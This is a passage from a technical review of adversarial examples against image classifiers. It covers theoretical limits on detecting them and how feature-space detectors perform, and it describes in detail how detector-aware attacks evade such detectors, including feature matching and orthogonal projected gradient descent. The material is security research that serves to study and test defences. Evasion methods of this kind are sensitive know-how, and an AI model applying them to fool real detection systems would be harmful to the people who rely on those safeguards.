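A small total variation doesn't mean that an attack works, since an attack that changes nothing has a total variation of 0. A highly successful attack must produce a large total variation from the source class. Suppose an attack changes the label of 95% of the clean cat images that a network labels correctly. The region of feature space labelled "not cat" contained none of these images before the attack and contains 95% of them afterwards, so the total variation between the clean and attacked images is at least 0.95. The attacked images are therefore not distributed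 like clean data of their true class, so this can't be the reason if the attack is hard to detect. A deployed detector can't use the difference because it doesn't have the true label.

### Close but easy to detect

A small Euclidean distance doesn't guarantee a small total variation. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres $\Delta$ apart,

$$\mathrm{TV} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

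where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If an attack shifts a feature by 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the total variation is about 0.99, and the best possible detector catches over 99.9% of the examples at 5% false positives. If the attack shifts a feature by 3 and the standard deviation is also 3, the total variation is about 0.38. The inequality then permits 43% detection at 5% false positives, and the best detector actually manages 26%. The shift that is six times as large is much harder to detect.

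*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) treats the total variation between two such distributions as a function only of the distance between their centres, which works because $\sigma$ is fixed. In a real feature space the spread varies by direction, so distance alone doesn't determine how detectable an attack is.

Small shifts also add up across features. Suppose an attack moves each of 100 independent features by 0.3 standard deviations. The total variation distance between clean and attacked data is only 0.12 for any one feature, but the combined shift across all 100 is $0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$ standard deviations, which gives a total variation distance of 0.87.

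A shift is easier to detect across many images from one attacker than in a single image. For a shift of one standard deviation, the total variation distance between clean and adversarial data rises from 0.38 for one image to 0.99 for 25 independent images. This helps explain why a statistical test in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) flagged, with high confidence, sets of 10 to 100 inputs that contained adversarial examples. A clear difference between two sets is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a single image.

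### Predicted labels and choice of layer

A detector usually has the predicted label as well as the features, so it can compare an image labelled "dog" with clean images that also get the label "dog". Comparing within a label can make detection look easier or harder than comparing with all clean data. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and an attack gives every image features distributed like those of clean dogs. Compared with all clean data, the total variation is 0.9, because the share of dogs has gone from 10% to 100%, but a detector can use that difference only by flagging every image labelled "dog". Among those images the total variation is 0, so no detector that uses these features can beat guessing.

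The reverse can happen in an early layer. Valentim and colleagues found that attacked images mostly overlapped with their originals there, so a cat image that the model now classifies as "dog" still has the early features of a cat. Those features are ordinary among clean images as a whole but very unusual among clean images labelled "dog".

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) look for a related mismatch by comparing an image's neighbours, and those neighbours' labels, in two spaces. The first is the classifier's feature space. The second comes from rounding each pixel up or down to a prime number, with the direction set by a secret key. A small perturbation should push the image towards the wrong class in feature space, while rounding should remove much of the perturbation in the second space. They prove that a mismatch appears, given assumptions about the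 variance of the features and the spacing of the primes. But at a resolution of 10,000 levels, rounding cancels only changes of up to 0.0018, about half the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Kaul and colleagues argue that larger changes also leave a detectable mismatch.

No layer can contain more information than the input. The network computes every layer from the pixels, so any set of layer values that triggers an alarm corresponds to a set of images, and a detector that used that set of images directly would raise the same alarms. The total variation between clean and adversarial data in any layer is therefore at most the total variation between the images themselves. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), which is about monitors for AI agents, makes the general point that a detector can't distinguish two distributions that are identical in the representation it uses.

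Adversarial examples that match clean dogs perfectly in the penultimate layer can still differ from them in the pixels or in an earlier layer, so detectors that use those might catch them. With limited data, though, a difference can be easier to find in features, as it was for Gao and colleagues.

### Robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

The total variation bound applies to one fixed attack, but attackers may adapt to a detector in use. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a result about the worst such attackers could do.

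Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects. From any such detector, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

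1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

For example, if $\epsilon = 8/255$ and an attacker has changed each pixel by at most $4/255$, the original image lies within $4/255$ of $\hat{x}$. The detector accepts the original, so the search must find at least one accepted image. Any image it finds is within $4/255$ of $\hat{x}$, and so within $8/255$ of the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label it gives that image is correct.

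The idea comes from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. But for a neural network, the search is an intractable optimisation problem. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input whenever some image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. This construction is also inefficient, and the detector may reject some clean images.

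Classifiers of this kind are too slow to use in practice, but they can be used to check claims about detectors against the better-tested results on classifiers. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, adding up each one's false positives, missed attacks and ordinary errors to get a cautious estimate of the robust accuracy it claimed. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier with higher robust accuracy than the best that then existed. Three of those 12 detectors use feature-space measures described earlier: kernel density (Feinman and colleagues), LID (Ma and colleagues) and Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues).

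| Detector | Data and perturbation budget | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Euclidean 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, Euclidean 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel | At least 81% | 59% |

Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification or their results don't hold against the worst attack. Tramèr leans towards the second explanation, since most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks and stronger attacks later broke several of them. In one case, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) claimed robustness on MNIST at a Euclidean budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often just substitute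 that clean digit.

Tramèr acknowledges a gap in the argument. The argument shows that a robust detector implies a robust but slow classifier, and slow robust classifiers may be easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this because robust training seems to be limited by data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, also fit the theory. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at $4/255$ and the best certified detector had 37% at $8/255$.

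A detector can still catch attackers who don't know about it or can't find inputs that evade it, and it may cover twice the distance that a classifier does. The theorem doesn't directly limit a guarantee that depends on a secret key, as in the method of Kaul and colleagues, because Tramèr's definition counts every bad input within $\epsilon$, whether or not anyone could find it. But a claim that distance in feature space detects all attacks within some budget also implies a robust classifier at half that budget.

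### Are adversarial examples unavoidable in high dimensions?

Other theorems address how close the nearest adversarial example is to a clean input. They measure distance from that original input, mostly in pixel space, so they bear on how easily attacks succeed but not on where the adversarial example lies in feature space.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studied an artificial task: telling apart points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions. The trained models made very few errors, yet most correctly classified points lay close to one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version that applies even to a classifier with no errors on clean data. Suppose the data lie on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and a classifier assigns some class to at most half of the sphere. Then a random point of that class is either misclassified already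 or has an adversarial example within $\epsilon$, with probability at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}.$$

Here $V$ is the peak density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. The bound holds because, in high dimensions, if a region covers half of a sphere, nearly all the rest lies within a short distance of it. For an evenly spread class ($V = 1$) and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the probability is at least 62% in 101 dimensions and 99.6% in 1,001. For a more concentrated class with $V = 1{,}000$, the bound is negative in both cases, so it gives no guarantee.

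The result therefore depends on how spread out the data are. Shafahi and colleagues showed this with enlarged MNIST digits, in which a block of identical pixels replaces each original pixel. Doubling the width and height quadruples the dimension, but it also doubles both the length of the image vector and the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. They also note that the theorem need not apply to a classifier with a "don't know" option, although an attacker could still push images into that category.

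*On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020) proves a similar result that applies in feature space. (The paper uses "stealth attack" to mean secretly editing the model, not the input.) If a class is spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of it lies in the outer 5% of the radius. If other classes begin just outside the ball, a short move is enough to change the label of most clean examples. The theorem also assumes that the data aren't locally concentrated. A nearby point in feature space is useful to an attacker only if some permitted image has those features.

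In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its data in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Such concentration isn't sufficient, since two classes might occupy the same small region. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist, although the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. This is consistent with the result of Shafahi and colleagues, whose guarantee becomes vacuous for data this concentrated.

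Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested which situation applies to real images. They used photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures, each at several resolutions. For each class, they estimated the volume of a box around its images and wrote it as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means more concentrated data. For the seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96.

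The inevitability theorem for images is informative only if $\lambda$ is below about $\pi$ times the mean squared change per pixel. That change is typically $10^{-4}$ or less, so the limit is about 0.0003 or lower. Even a $\lambda$ of 0.80 is over 2,000 times that, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these images. The rise in $\lambda$ is less certain, because the team had to create most of the images by flipping, rotating and otherwise varying a few hundred originals per class. At 96 by 96 there were barely more images than dimensions, which tends to make the box too thin.

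Attacks nevertheless got easier as resolution increased. The team trained 64 models on each dataset, some with defences, and measured the mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the change needed for the most robust model at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures. The typical change to a pixel fell by a factor of about 2.4 to 4.5.

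The researchers leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks are responsible. High resolution doesn't by itself force a classifier to be more fragile, which counts against geometry alone. Someone could shrink a 256 by 256 image to 64 by 64 by averaging each block of 16 pixels, then pass it to a low-resolution classifier. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combined system would be at least as hard to fool as the low-resolution classifier. The experiments shrank images by interpolation, so this argument doesn't match them exactly. It seems more likely that trained networks learn to rely on fine detail, which improves their accuracy on clean images but also gives attackers more to exploit.

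## Detectors that measure distance in feature space

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues built adversarial examples that look like one image to a person but have almost the same features as another. They called these feature adversaries. It is hard to get closer to clean data in feature space while still changing the label, so feature adversaries are a useful extreme to compare ordinary attacks against.

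### Copying another image's features

The attack needs a source image $I_s$, which the result should resemble, and a guide image $I_g$ from a different class. If $\phi_k(I)$ stands for the activations of image $I$ at layer $k$, the attacker solves

$$\min_I \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta.$$

The objective contains no class label. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that the attacker only has to choose a target image and a layer. Sabour and colleagues usually set $\delta$ to 10 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255. They mostly attacked CaffeNet, an early classifier for ImageNet, which is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

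For 100 random source-guide pairs, CaffeNet still gave 95 of the adversarial images the guide's label and none the source's. The team measured closeness in feature space by dividing the distance from the adversarial image to the guide by the distance from the source to the guide. The ratio is 0 when the adversarial image's features match the guide's exactly and 1 when they are no closer to the guide's than the source's were.

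| Layer under attack | $\delta = 5$ | $\delta = 10$ | $\delta = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

In the penultimate layer, the adversarial image was often the guide's nearest neighbour. It also lay much nearer to the guide than clean images of the guide's class usually lie to their own nearest neighbours. In 71 of 100 pairs, the adversarial image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. The adversarial images were usually far from their source images, and only 8% stayed closer to them than the average distance between two images of the source class.

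Sabour and colleagues also modelled the clean images around each guide as a Gaussian distribution and found that the adversarial image fitted it about as well as the guide's real neighbours did. In the same test, examples from the original attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which aims only for a wrong label, fitted poorly and lay farther from their nearest clean neighbours. Both attacks change the label, so closeness to clean data was not necessary for success.

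The closeness also didn't depend on anything the network had learned. When the team replaced CaffeNet's weights with random orthogonal ones, the ratio in the penultimate layer at $\delta = 10$ was again 0.12. Predictive but fragile features can't explain this, because an untrained network has learned no predictive features.

Sabour and colleagues left detection for later work. Suppose a detector scores an image by its distance to the nearest stored clean image in the penultimate layer. By the triangle inequality, the scores of the adversarial image and the clean guide image can differ by at most the distance between them in that layer. If that distance is tiny, the two scores are almost the same. A detector that also uses earlier layers has more information to tell the images apart, because when Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the activations, the reconstructions from lower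 layers still resembled the source.

The attack worked less well on small images and handwritten digits, some of which needed changes large enough to leave visible traces of the guide image. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), which proposes a detector based on an input's nearest training examples in each layer, reports a similar problem. Feature adversaries aimed at that detector often looked ambiguous even though the changes were within the usual limits for such data, so their new labels may be partly correct.

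### Where ordinary attacks land

Most attackers want only a wrong label. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, measured where the features end up when an attack has only this goal. From ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs they made 500,000 adversarial images, each aimed at one of the ten classes that the networks ranked least likely for that photograph. The attack targeted three standard networks at once. Their accuracy fell from 54–68% to 0.32% or less, so each network mislabeled more than 99% of the adversarial images.

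They then calculated two ratios in the last convolutional layer. The first divides an adversarial image's average distance to clean images of its true class by the average distance among those clean images. The second divides the adversarial image's average distance to clean images of the target class by the average distance between the two classes. Finally, they built a detector by fitting a Gaussian to each class's clean features. It flags an image if its features are improbable for the predicted class.

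| Network | Ratio for the true class | Ratio for the target class | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

So the features had left the true class and moved towards the target class, but they could still be outside it even with a second ratio below 1. If two classes are 10 apart on average and images within the target class are 6 apart, a ratio of 0.80 puts the adversarial image 8 away from the target class, so it is still an outlier. The detector's results suggest that roughly this happened.

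Attack success was nearly identical on the three networks, but detectability differed. The AUROC rises with the first ratio and has no clear relation to the second, although three networks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Dong and colleagues then retrained the networks with a penalty for making an adversarial image's features differ from those of its original. On the retrained networks, the first ratio fell to about 0.98 and the second rose to around 0.9, so the same images now lay closer to their true class and farther from the target. Judging by the accuracies, the attack's success rate dropped to between about 17% and 28% as the images moved closer to their true class. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the attack, because the team had built the images against the old weights.

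*FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) reconstructed images from the deep features of ordinary adversarial examples and found that the features still carried high-level information about the clean original. The paper attributes this to the attacks' objectives, which involve only the class scores. Such objectives give an attacker no reason to remove the remaining information about the true class once the label is wrong, and a detector can look for that information.

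In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020), Joe, Hamm and colleagues show t-SNE plots of MNIST digits in which adversarial examples form their own clusters, which overlap with the clean clusters of the predicted class. They consider this overlap a fundamental limit on detectors that use distance. However, the attack in their first plot directly minimised the distance to the centre of the target class, so the closeness was by design. They report similar overlaps for an ordinary classifier and for networks with three existing defences, one of them based on LID, but again only on t-SNE plots.

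Their remedy also suggests that "fundamental" is too strong a word. They trained a new network to map adversarial examples to a cluster separate from all the clean ones. This could only work because the images themselves still differed from clean images, so the overlap was specific to the original network's learned features.

### How the early detectors score an image

Four detectors from 2017 to 2019 shaped most of the later work. Three of them use measures defined in the first section. Feinman and colleagues flag an image if its kernel density for the predicted class is low, Ma and colleagues flag it if its LID is high, and Lee and colleagues flag it if its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is large.

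These scores can give conflicting results for the same image. In the toy example, with the centre of the dogs again standing in for all clean dogs, a kernel density with a bandwidth of 2 gives 0.14 for A, 0.99 for B and less than 0.001 for D. The Mahalanobis distances, with the same standard deviations as before, are 1.4, 2 and 50. Both detectors would flag D. But B looks ordinary and A doubtful by kernel density, while A looks slightly more ordinary than B by Mahalanobis distance.

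All three detectors did so well in their inventors' tests that Tramèr found the implied robustness hard to believe. Later attackers who took such detectors into account did much better against them.

The fourth detector doesn't measure distance to clean data at all. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise $\eta$ to an image many times and measure how its features move. If the network labels the image $y$, they calculate for every other class $z$

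$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[(w_z - w_y)^\top \left(f(x+\eta) - f(x)\right)\right],$$

which is the average amount by which noise shifts the scores from $y$ towards $z$. They standardise this number using clean images and flag the input if it exceeds a threshold for any $z$. The noise pushes a clean image's features in no particular direction. With an adversarial example, it partly undoes the attack, so the features drift back towards the true class, though rarely far enough to restore the right label.

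Roth and colleagues investigated why the examples were so easy to detect. They found that PGD moved the features much farther than random noise of about the same size did, mostly in the direction that separates the true class from the wrong one. In pixels, each example was still less than a tenth as far from its original as from any other image in the dataset. The adversarial examples were also farther than clean images from the nearest decision boundary, with an average change of 0.37 needed to cross it, compared with 0.27 for clean images.

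### Success and detection side by side

Few papers report attack success and detection in the same setting. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from two that do. The success rates in the first five rows are calculated from the accuracies that Roth and colleagues give for clean and attacked images. The last two rows are from *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020), in which Xu, Tao and colleagues tried the same noise test on PGD and on their own attack.

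| Network | Attack | Success rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | PGD | 97% | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| 7-layer network | PGD | 96% | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| 4-layer network | PGD | 80% | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| 7-layer network | PGD, Euclidean budget | 95% | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| 7-layer network | Carlini-Wagner | 96% | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | Nearly 100% | 99.6% | 0.95% |
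| ResNet-18 | Style attack | 100% | 0.04% | 0.95% |

Against the Wide ResNet, PGD almost always succeeded, but the test missed fewer than 1% of its examples, so hardly any undetected successes remained.

Roth and colleagues also varied the strength of PGD in two ways, by shrinking the budget and by applying only a random fraction of the pixel changes. As the attack got weaker, it succeeded less often and was detected less often. We would expect this if an attack's examples look close to clean data because the attack is weak. The result counts against the idea that closeness makes an attack both stealthier and more successful, since within this one family of attacks the stealthier versions failed more often.

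The Carlini-Wagner attack is better evidence for the inference. Despite its minimal changes, it succeeded as often as PGD on the same network and escaped detection somewhat more often, even though the test raised more false alarms. But this advantage depends on the detector. Roth and colleagues quote results for feature squeezing, which simplifies the image and checks whether the prediction changes. At under 5% false positives on CIFAR-10, it caught 100% of Carlini-Wagner examples and only 55% of PGD examples, so by those figures PGD is the stealthier attack.

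The style attack by Xu and colleagues is a much bigger exception. It alters an image's colours, textures and outlines in ways that people tend to accept as natural. An encoder (the early layers of a standard network) turns the image into a stack of feature maps, called channels. The attacker changes the mean and standard deviation of each channel but keeps the pattern within it, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. The attacker keeps adjusting these statistics until the classifier gives the wrong label.

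The noise test flagged only 0.04% of these examples, a lower rate than on clean images, even though the attacker had not taken the detector into account. On ImageNet the same test flagged 25% of them, but also 19% of clean images. The nearest-neighbour detector from *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* did badly on everything. With a ResNet-18, it flagged 11% of PGD examples and 5% of the style examples.

Were the style examples closer to clean data in feature space? Xu and colleagues measured distance to the original, though on other networks, which had gone through adversarial training. These are the figures for one of them, trained on CIFAR-10 with the method of Mądry and colleagues, with success rates again calculated from accuracies:

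| Change to the image | Euclidean distance in pixels | Euclidean distance in features | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.5 | 41.7 | 47% |
| Encoding and decoding only | 1.9 | 25.1 | Under 1% |
| Style attack | 4.1 | 43.4 | 91% |

The style attack moved the features about as far as PGD did and changed the pixels far more, yet it succeeded almost twice as often. Passing an image through the encoder and decoder with no attack produced more than half of that feature distance but almost no errors. Distance to the original is therefore a poor predictor here of whether an attack works.

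The comparison has two limitations. Xu and colleagues used features from an early layer of the encoder and, before measuring distance, removed each channel's mean and standard deviation, the quantities that the attack changes. The two attacks also had different pixel budgets, so some of the extra success may come from the larger change to the image.

### CLIP embeddings

Some more recent detectors don't use the features of the classifier under attack. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to place images and matching captions close together in a shared space. The detector calculates an image's similarity to each of ten captions, such as "An image with noise". From 200 clean images it learns the main direction in which these ten similarities vary, and it scores new images along that direction.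 The captions need to be chosen carefully, since "A noisy image" turned out to be useless.

As the perturbation budget grew, the attacked images' CLIP embeddings moved steadily farther from those of clean images. The attacker never targeted CLIP, so perturbations built to fool one network can also change another network's features.

Krakover and colleagues tested seven attacks on a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They also reran the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, once with settings tuned for each attack and once without knowledge of the attack. The table gives the AUROC for attacks on a ResNet-34. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of four attacks, and Square is a black-box attack.

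| Attack | CLIP detector | Mahalanobis, tuned to the attack | Mahalanobis, not tuned to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| AutoAttack | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| BIM | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Square | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| DeepFool | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The CLIP detector did worst on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, on this network and the other three. The obvious explanation is that there was less to detect, since these two attacks search for a small change while the other five used a fixed budget of 8/255 per pixel. Krakover and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the two attacks' perturbations tend to follow edges already in the image, while the others look more like noise, to which CLIP is sensitive.

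Attacks with equal budgets weren't equally detectable either. On another network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, AUROCs for the five attacks with the 8/255 budget ranged from 0.83 for BIM to 0.98 for Square. The black-box attacks that Panebianco and colleagues compared also varied widely at a fixed budget. Krakover and colleagues give no attack success rates, so their results don't show whether the attacks that were harder to detect also failed more often.

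### Do high-confidence examples escape more often?

An attacker can push an input past the decision boundary until the network is very confident in the wrong label. The Carlini-Wagner attack controls this with a parameter $\kappa$, which requires the logit of the wrong class $t$ to exceed that of every other class by at least $\kappa$. The features then lie at least $\kappa/\|w_t - w_z\|$ beyond the boundary with any other class $z$, by the margin formula from the previous section.

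Greater confidence brings an adversarial example closer to clean data of the predicted class only up to a point, and then moves it further away. In the toy example, moving from A to B raises the kernel density from 0.14 to 0.99. The network is more confident about a point at (12, 0) than about B, but that point is 6 away from the dogs' centre and has a kernel density of about 0.0001.

A direct test would be to raise $\kappa$ step by step and record the detection rate, but the available evidence is less direct. Roth and colleagues ran PGD for between 10 and 1,000 iterations at the same budget, and their detection rate barely changed. Extra iterations normally increase the network's confidence in the wrong label, so moving deeper into the wrong class seems to have made little difference to this detector.

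The reruns by Krakover and colleagues gave mixed results. On a Wide ResNet, the tuned Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC above 0.99 for PGD and BIM, which keep perturbing the image after the label flips, but only about 0.55 for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which normally stop near the decision boundary. In this test, examples farther past the boundary were much easier to detect, but they also changed the image more.

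On ResNet-34, the untuned detector had an AUROC of 0.13 against PGD, meaning that it scored a clean image as more suspicious than a PGD example 87% of the time. This could mean that PGD's examples lay closer to the class centres than clean images do, but it could also be a side effect of calibration. The tuned and untuned versions have identical scores for FGSM on all four networks, so the team probably calibrated the untuned version on FGSM, and settings that suit FGSM may be wrong for PGD. The tuned version reached 0.92 against PGD, so the examples were clearly distinguishable from clean images.

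### Testing a batch at a time

All the detectors so far judge one image at a time. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, instead test whether a batch of recent inputs comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean images. Their method combines two statistics. The first compares how spread out the penultimate-layer features are. With a kernel $k$, the spread of a set is

$$V = \mathbb{E}[k(f(x), f(x))] - \mathbb{E}[k(f(x), f(x'))],$$

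where $x$ and $x'$ are two different images from the set. For a Gaussian kernel the first term is always 1, so $V$ is simply 1 minus the average similarity between two images. The second statistic adds noise to each image, as Roth and colleagues do, and compares how the features vary in response. To set the threshold, the team repeatedly shuffles the reference images and the batch together, which keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%.

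The table shows the share of batches flagged under PGD at a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The MMD test is from Gao and colleagues.

| Test | 10 images, all adversarial | 50 images, all adversarial | 50 images, 80% clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Spread of the features only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Both statistics (USAD) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

In batches of ten images, the MMD test missed most of the adversarial batches, while comparing the spread of the features caught all of them. Zhou and colleagues explain that MMD mainly responds to a shift in the average of the features (after the kernel's transformation), while the adversarial images differed more in their spread. Someone who measured only MMD on these small batches could easily have concluded that the adversarial examples were close to clean data.

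Larger perturbation budgets made detection easier. With 50 adversarial images per batch, USAD flagged essentially every batch under all five attacks once the budget reached 4/255. The two statistics on their own needed budgets of up to 6/255 to do the same. Zhou and colleagues don't report attack success alongside these detection rates, but the experiments by Roth and colleagues suggest that it would also rise with the budget.

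These rates can't be compared with those for single images, because small differences add up over a batch. A batch test also reacts to harmless changes, such as a different mix of ordinary photographs. Its power depends on the share of adversarial images in the batch. When four in five of the 50 images were clean, USAD missed about two thirds of the batches, although the adversarial examples were no closer to clean data than before.

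## Attacks that are rewarded for staying close

Most attacks in the previous section did not optimize for distance in feature space, and researchers measured it afterwards. These measurements are weak evidence about cause, because an attack whose examples land close to clean data may differ from other attacks in many other ways. A better test is to add a distance term to an attack's objective and keep everything else the same, so that any change in success or detection can be attributed to the term.

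Most experiments of this kind come from work on detector-aware attacks. When a detector scores an example by its distance to clean data, an attacker who lowers the score also moves the example closer to that data.

### The kernel-density detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know that the detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew how the defender had trained it, but not the resulting parameters or the exact training data. All ten detectors failed against the second attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

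One of the ten was the kernel-density detector of Feinman and colleagues, which flags an image if its features lie in a sparse region of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against an attack that ignored it and so had no reward for staying close to clean data. For 80% of test images, the adversarial example had a higher density in the wrong class than the original had in the right one. On MNIST, the same attack also changed the labels, but the detector caught its examples, so high density wasn't necessary to change a label.

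To get past the detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a reward for density. They searched for the altered digit $x'$ that minimised

$$\|x'-x\|^2 + c\,\bigl(\ell(x') + \max(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\; 0)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives the target label, KDE is the kernel density and $c$ is a weight. They set $\epsilon$ so that the last term disappears once the density is higher than that of half the training digits. The attack worked, but the average Euclidean change to a digit rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is enough for people to start noticing. It worked equally well, and with the same average change, for an attacker who estimated the density from a separate 5% of the training data.

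Because this attack has no fixed budget, the density condition makes the change larger instead of lowering the success rate. For a digit that needs the average change in both cases, a budget of 3 is enough to flip it without the density condition but not with it. Staying close to the predicted class made the attack harder for the detector to catch, but it also made the attack more visible to people and would have lowered its success rate at a fixed budget.

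### Copying a clean image of another class

An attacker can also try to match the features of a single clean image, as Sabour and colleagues did with their feature adversaries. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used this idea against several of the 13 defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and they broke all 13. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had already included detector-aware or defence-aware attacks.

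One of these defences combined a classifier built from generative models with a detector that rejected unusual class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the classifier did not work on the pixels directly but on features from an intermediate layer of an ordinary network. PGD against the classifier alone cut its accuracy to below 5%, and the detector caught about 10% of the attacks. Minimising the detector's score directly was slow and didn't work. Tramèr and colleagues then chose a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

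$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the intermediate features. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, this attack fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

The label and the detector's score both depend only on those features, so an adversarial example that matches a clean image closely enough gets the same label and nearly the same score. In this case, closeness to clean data brings both success and stealth, as long as the clean data is of the wrong class.

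The same paper explains why the noise test of Roth and colleagues detected standard attacks. PGD makes the classifier more confident than it usually is on clean images, while the Carlini-Wagner attack stops closer to the decision boundary than clean images usually are, so a little noise easily changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues therefore made each adversarial example match the class scores of a clean image from another class, which gave it an ordinary level of confidence. On a Wide ResNet, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the noise test detected only 17% of the examples. When they also averaged the attack's objective over random noise, the test detected none.

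They expected this attack to work less well on an adversarially trained classifier, where it is hard to make one image's scores match another's. The perturbation budget limits how closely an attacker can match them.

### Why adding two losses can fail

To fool a classifier and a detector together, the obvious method is to add two losses and minimise

$$L_c(x') + \lambda L_d(x').$$

Here $L_c$ is low when the classifier gives the target label, $L_d$ is low when the detector does not flag the input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain why minimizing the combined loss often fails even when a good adversarial example exists.

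The attack can waste its budget on a condition it has already met. Suppose that both losses must fall below zero and that $\lambda = 1$. An image with losses of 1 and −5 has a total of −4, which is lower than the total of −2 for an image with losses of −1 and −1. Minimising the sum therefore selects the first image, although only the second fools both models. A different $\lambda$ might fix this, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance, and that value may change during the attack.

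The gradients can also point in nearly opposite directions, so a step that fools the classifier alarms the detector and the next step undoes it. Bryniarski and colleagues' solution is to work on one condition at a time. Their attack changes the image to fool the classifier until the label flips, then turns to the detector, and goes back if the label is lost. In the orthogonal version, it also removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition. If $g_c$ and $g_d$ are the gradients of the two losses, a step on the classifier uses

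$$g_c - \frac{g_c^\top g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\,g_d.$$

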